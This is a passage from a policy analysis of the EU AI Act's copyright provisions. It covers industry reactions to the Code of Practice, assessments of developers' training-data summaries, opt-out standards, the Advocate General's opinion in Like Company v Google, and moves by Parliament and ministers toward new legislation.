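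Google was more openly critical. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on the same day as the joint statement, it warned that "departures from EU copyright law" and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. It did not identify the departures. According to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), Google nevertheless signed the code without opting out of any measure.

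Meta refused to sign the Code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes a LinkedIn post by Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he added that this would "throttle the development and deployment" of the most advanced models in Europe. Kaplan does not single out copyright in these remarks, so Meta's refusal is weak evidence that the copyright chapter is strict.

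Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July that Elon Musk's company xAI would sign only the code's safety and security chapter. xAI called the copyright provisions an over-reach. It must still comply with the AI Act's copyright duties, but has to show the AI Office by other means that it does.

In its letter to the French National Assembly, the Commission treated the signatures as a sign of success, saying that 27 "major" AI players had signed. That description was generous, since the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 28 full signatories in April 2026, including little-known ones such as Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. By September 2026 the Commission listed only 21. Eight signatories had gone, including those three, and one had joined. All the large developers remained.

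### An economist's case against the copyright rules

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, objects to the underlying copyright rules as well as to parts of the Code, which is a broader argument than the companies make. In Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), he argues that AI models improve with more training data and that copyright reduces the supply of that data and raises its price. Developers would have to negotiate with millions of rightsholders online, and for many small websites the negotiations would cost more than the licence was worth.

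Collecting societies exist partly to solve this problem, because a company can get one licence for many works. Martens doubts that they can solve it for AI. Someone would still have to work out how much each work had contributed to a model, and societies in different countries would set different rules and prices. He also thinks that developers would not retrain their models to suit Europe, so the EU could lose access to the best models if its rules were strict.

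Martens would let companies train on anything they can lawfully access and apply copyright to what the models produce. He compares this to patents, where anyone may study a published invention but only the owner may exploit it commercially. The comparison is imperfect because a patent owner can stop competitors from using the invention itself, whereas a songwriter under Martens's proposal could act only against outputs that came too close to her songs. She would have no claim against large numbers of new songs that competed with hers without copying them, and the coalition complains of that kind of "unfair competition" in its joint statement.

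Martens is a useful source because he agrees with the coalition that the package weakens enforcement, even though he wants weaker copyright rules. He writes that "subtle weakening", together with vague wording, persuaded most of the major developers to sign the Code. His main example, the short list of domains, doesn't explain why they signed, because it comes from the template, which applies to every provider whether or not it signs the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced before the template came out that they would sign. The Code's vague wording could have made signing easier, but neither company gave that as a reason.

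### What criticism from both sides shows

Criticism from both sides does not show that the Commission found a reasonable middle. Rightsholders called the package a betrayal and technology companies called it excessive, but both expected the Commission to revise the documents later. Each therefore had an interest in complaining whatever the result, even if it had won most of what it wanted.

The two sides also often objected to different things. Google and Microsoft had opposed checks on third-party datasets, and the drafters removed them, so only the rightsholders still objected. The rightsholders gained ground on complaint handling, and CCIA objected. Both sides criticised the process for new opt-outs, mainly because the drafters had put off the decision. The final documents are closer to what the industry wanted on the two measures that would have told authors most about the use of their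 works: a list of works and checks on third-party datasets.

The Act requires a summary detailed enough to help rightsholders exercise their rights, while taking due account of trade secrets, not a midpoint between the lobbies. Whether a template halfway between a list of every work and a list of data types meets that requirement depends on what rightsholders can learn from the summaries companies publish.

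## The disputed points tested: summaries, opt-outs and the legality of training

### The first summaries

The large developers were slow to publish anything resembling the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties took effect, and Google launched Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies gave only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models.

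*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first detailed assessment of the summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research. In January 2026 they looked for summaries with search engines and AI search tools, then checked model pages, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them. They then used an index of open models to identify other developers, and ended up with four summaries and a Microsoft document about Phi-4 that resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act.

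They scored the five documents on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given its name and, separately, its contact details. Each point earned 1, 0.5 or 0, and the more important ones carried more weight. The "transparency" score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" covers how easily readers can access and understand the information.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
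|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A summary can score well for usefulness because it is easy to find and understand, even if a songwriter can learn nothing about her songs from it. Bria AI says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data, so the company could score 95% with a short document. The researchers did not rate the usefulness of the scraped-data section for Apertus and SmolLM because it did not apply, and Bielik scored only 51% on it. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about the domain lists, which matter most to rightsholders. The researchers also acknowledge that no rightsholders helped to design or check the scoring.

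The study shows that small organisations can fill in the template well. That makes it harder for large companies to argue that the template is unworkable, although developers that trained mainly on public datasets probably find it easier to complete.

### What the large developers have published since

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In mid-2026, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but still none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College group behind the January study, found 39 summaries by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, including at least one from each of the six companies that had published nothing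 in January.

The summaries did not get better as more were published. None of the six companies has received a grade above C+ for either transparency or usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, the same grades as GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

The most serious gap is that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, as the AI Accountability Lab reported in August. The group gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's summary gave no information about scraped domains, so it could neither support nor undermine Reddit's claim.

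Other answers were vague or incomplete. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up the web pages in it. Mistral did not name its crawlers. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

The tracker also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that should have a summary but for which the group could not find one. This count is preliminary and partly depends on when one summary can legally cover several related models. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The group counts the two separately, but if Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need a second summary unless the models differ significantly.

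### Faults in the template and faults in the answers

The coalition argued that the template would fail even if companies filled it in. So far, the large developers have mostly not filled in the part that would test this claim.

Under the template, a large company doesn't have to list the website of the composer in the earlier example, but it does have to list the video platform that carries her songs. A provider that omits the platform or doesn't name its crawlers is at fault. Requiring a broader list or the names of individual works would take a different template. Maynard thinks the template deliberately limits how much anyone can learn from a single summary, which is close to the coalition's own view.

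The summaries are hard to find partly because of the template and partly because of the providers. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The AI Office has not set up a central place for the summaries, and Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that it create one. They also recommend testing the template's fields with their intended users.

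Neither the study nor the tracker reports a case in which a summary helped a rightsholder win a licence or a lawsuit. This supports the coalition's prediction that the summaries would be of little use, but doesn't show that the 10% rule was the reason. Even a list of the top 10% of domains would have given publishers of large websites more information than they have now.

### What the AI Office has done about it

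Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Companies that don't answer will get a second request, and can be fined if they ignore that too.

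The requests are a preliminary step towards a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission has not named the companies and, as of early December, does not appear to have fined anyone over a summary.

It is also unclear whether the requests address the main problem. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that published a vague summary and answered the questions would fall into neither group.

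The AI Office could pursue such a company without getting into copyright disputes. Under recital 108 of the Act, the office monitors compliance without assessing the training data work by work, and it can check whether a domain list is missing without assessing any works. Rightsholders may be able to report a missing list through the complaint tool the office has launched.

### Whether opt-outs work

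The Code provided for a process to agree on opt-outs other than robots.txt. The Commission opened a consultation on 1 December 2025 and, after extending the deadline, closed it on 23 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It planned to hold workshops and then publish a list of agreed solutions, which it would review every two years, according to MLex's *Input on AI and copyright compliance sought by EU Commission* (2025).

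CCIA's Boniface de Champris wrote in *Copyright & AI* (2026) that participants from all sides disagreed at the first workshop, in June, and that the Commission postponed the second. He also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations, leaving AI developers underrepresented. A year earlier, rightsholders had made a similar complaint about the workshops that only providers could attend.

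De Champris rejects all seven solutions the Commission had considered and singles out two. One is the TDM Reservation Protocol, which French publishers developed through a community group of the web standards body W3C. He objects that it is not a W3C standard and that interested parties did not have a balanced say in it. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, stores the opt-out in a file's metadata. He argues that metadata can be altered, often gets lost and does not reliably show who owns a work. He would rather have international standards bodies improve established protocols such as robots.txt.

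The objection about metadata is good. If a video platform strips the metadata from a songwriter's recording, it also removes the opt-out she stored there. Robots.txt doesn't help her either, because the platform controls that file. An improved version of robots.txt would solve her problem only if it let her opt out individual works on a website she does not run.

Opt-outs might work better with a registry based on digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content. A developer could then recognise the work in any copy, even one without metadata. In July 2026 the European Commission was still finishing a study of whether the EU could set up such a registry. The Commission describes it as an additional option and says it must respect the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, which does not let countries make copyright depend on registration. Authors who never registered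 would still need another way to opt out.

There is unusually broad agreement that the current situation is unsatisfactory. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of the same name, lists "No agreed standard" among the problems in *Key Issues* (2026), written in October, and proposes a standard and a registry. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system but writes that it needs "standardised, machine-readable reservations" to be effective.

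It is harder to find out whether companies obey existing opt-outs. Creative Commons says companies do not respect robots.txt, but offers no evidence in its short list of issues. The summaries don't settle the question, because the AI Accountability Lab found that providers rarely explain in them how they keep up with rightsholders' requests. The Lab also cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. If that is right, a company whose own crawler follows every instruction could still train on material that someone else collected by ignoring them. The Code's drafters had removed the commitment that dealt with such material.

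Unnamed crawlers also make opting out harder. A website owner who does not know what a company's crawler is called cannot block it by name in robots.txt. She can block all crawlers, but that may remove her site from search engines.

### Whether the TDM exception covers training

The work on opt-outs assumes that the TDM exception covers AI training, which the European Writers' Council had called "most doubtful". The question is now before the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the Court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google Ireland over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of which concern training.

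In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar takes the view that training involves copying protected works, so a developer needs either permission or an exception (Szpunar, 2026). He interprets the text and data mining (TDM) exception so that it can cover this copying.

He also applies the "three-step test", which limits copyright exceptions in EU and international law. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. Szpunar thinks the exception passes all three steps when applied to training. His conclusion on the second step is particularly unwelcome to the coalition, because its members regard licensing for AI training as part of the normal exploitation of their works.

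This part of the Opinion carries limited weight because Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions on training. He considers them hypothetical because nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini, and because the press publishers' right on which Like Company relies covers the online use of articles, which in his view does not include training. He discusses the questions anyway to assist the Court, but warns that some of his views are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

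Other lawyers had anticipated this problem. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the application of the exception to training the "billion-euro question", but described its connection to the facts of this case as "spurious at best".

Szpunar's first reason illustrates the rightsholders' difficulty. In his view, Like Company could not get a ruling on training without some basis for saying that Google had trained on its articles. A summary listing Like Company's website would provide at least a starting point.

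He does consider the questions about the chatbot's answers relevant. In his view, Gemini makes online use of a press publication when it retrieves news articles from the web to answer a user, and this may require the publisher's permission, depending on the circumstances. That could matter a great deal to newspapers, but it is much less help to a novelist or composer who objects to training, because the press publishers' right does not protect them.

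An Advocate General's Opinion does not bind the Court, so the judges could follow Szpunar on training, disagree with him or decline to answer. They do not appear to have ruled yet, and Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (2025) forecast that a judgment would not come before 2027.

If the Court adopts his interpretation, rightsholders will lose their broadest argument, that companies need a licence for all commercial training. The exception's two conditions, lawful access and respect for opt-outs, would still apply, so a developer that trained on pirated books would fall outside it. But the opt-out would become most authors' main protection, which would make the missing standard and domain lists more serious. If the Court took the opposite view, companies would need permission even for works whose owners had never opted out.

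### Parliament, the ministers and a new law

In the joint statement, the coalition asked the European Parliament and the member states to challenge how the Commission was applying the AI Act. Both have since supported the coalition's cause, but mostly by making different requests.

Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026. The MEP responsible was Axel Voss, whom GESAC had named as a host of the "Stay True to the Act" event. According to the European Commission, Parliament called for full enforcement of EU law, which is close to what the coalition wanted. It also called for more transparency, help with voluntary licensing and fair payment. But it considered the existing framework, including the AI Act, insufficient. The coalition, by contrast, had defended the Act in July 2025 and blamed the Commission. The Commission's account mentions no demand to withdraw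 or rewrite the Code or the template. The resolution is not legislation and does not oblige the Commission to propose any.

The governments later made a more direct request. On 20 November 2026, culture ministers from 15 countries, including Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Austria, put the subject on the agenda of their meeting in Brussels. Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that they asked the Commission to propose a law strengthening copyright in the age of AI as soon as possible. The 15 countries are a majority of the 27 member states, but their request does not commit the Council as a whole.

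GESAC called the ministers' initiative "a strong signal" and said it showed growing recognition that creators' rights and pay required legislation. Tobias Holzmüller, who runs the German collecting society GEMA, wrote that Europe was finally making progress on laws against the theft of copyrighted content by AI. This is a considerable change from the "Stay True to the Act" campaign, though GESAC can want the AI Act enforced and also ask for a stronger law. But the ministers were not asking for the package to be revised, and a new law would take years to help anyone whose works are in models already on sale.

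The Commission had already started work that could lead to such a law. In May 2026 it asked for views on whether EU copyright and AI rules were sufficient, ahead of a possible targeted proposal in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). It ran a second, more specific consultation from 29 September to 3 November. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* lists the use of protected content in AI as one of the consultation's four subjects, alongside online piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and copyright in scientific research.

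As part of its review, the Commission wants to know whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, which the template was supposed to provide. A future law could oblige companies to answer individual requests or disclose more about their sources, but the AI Office does not need a new law to demand the domain lists that the template already requires.

Reopening the 2019 copyright directive is also risky for rightsholders, because the Commission is examining the TDM exceptions themselves and other groups want them broadened. Creative Commons is asking for a wider research exception that would cover partnerships with private companies. Biga argues that the opt-out deprives Europe of some of the economic growth that an unrestricted exception could bring, and asks whether protecting creators at this stage is worth that loss.
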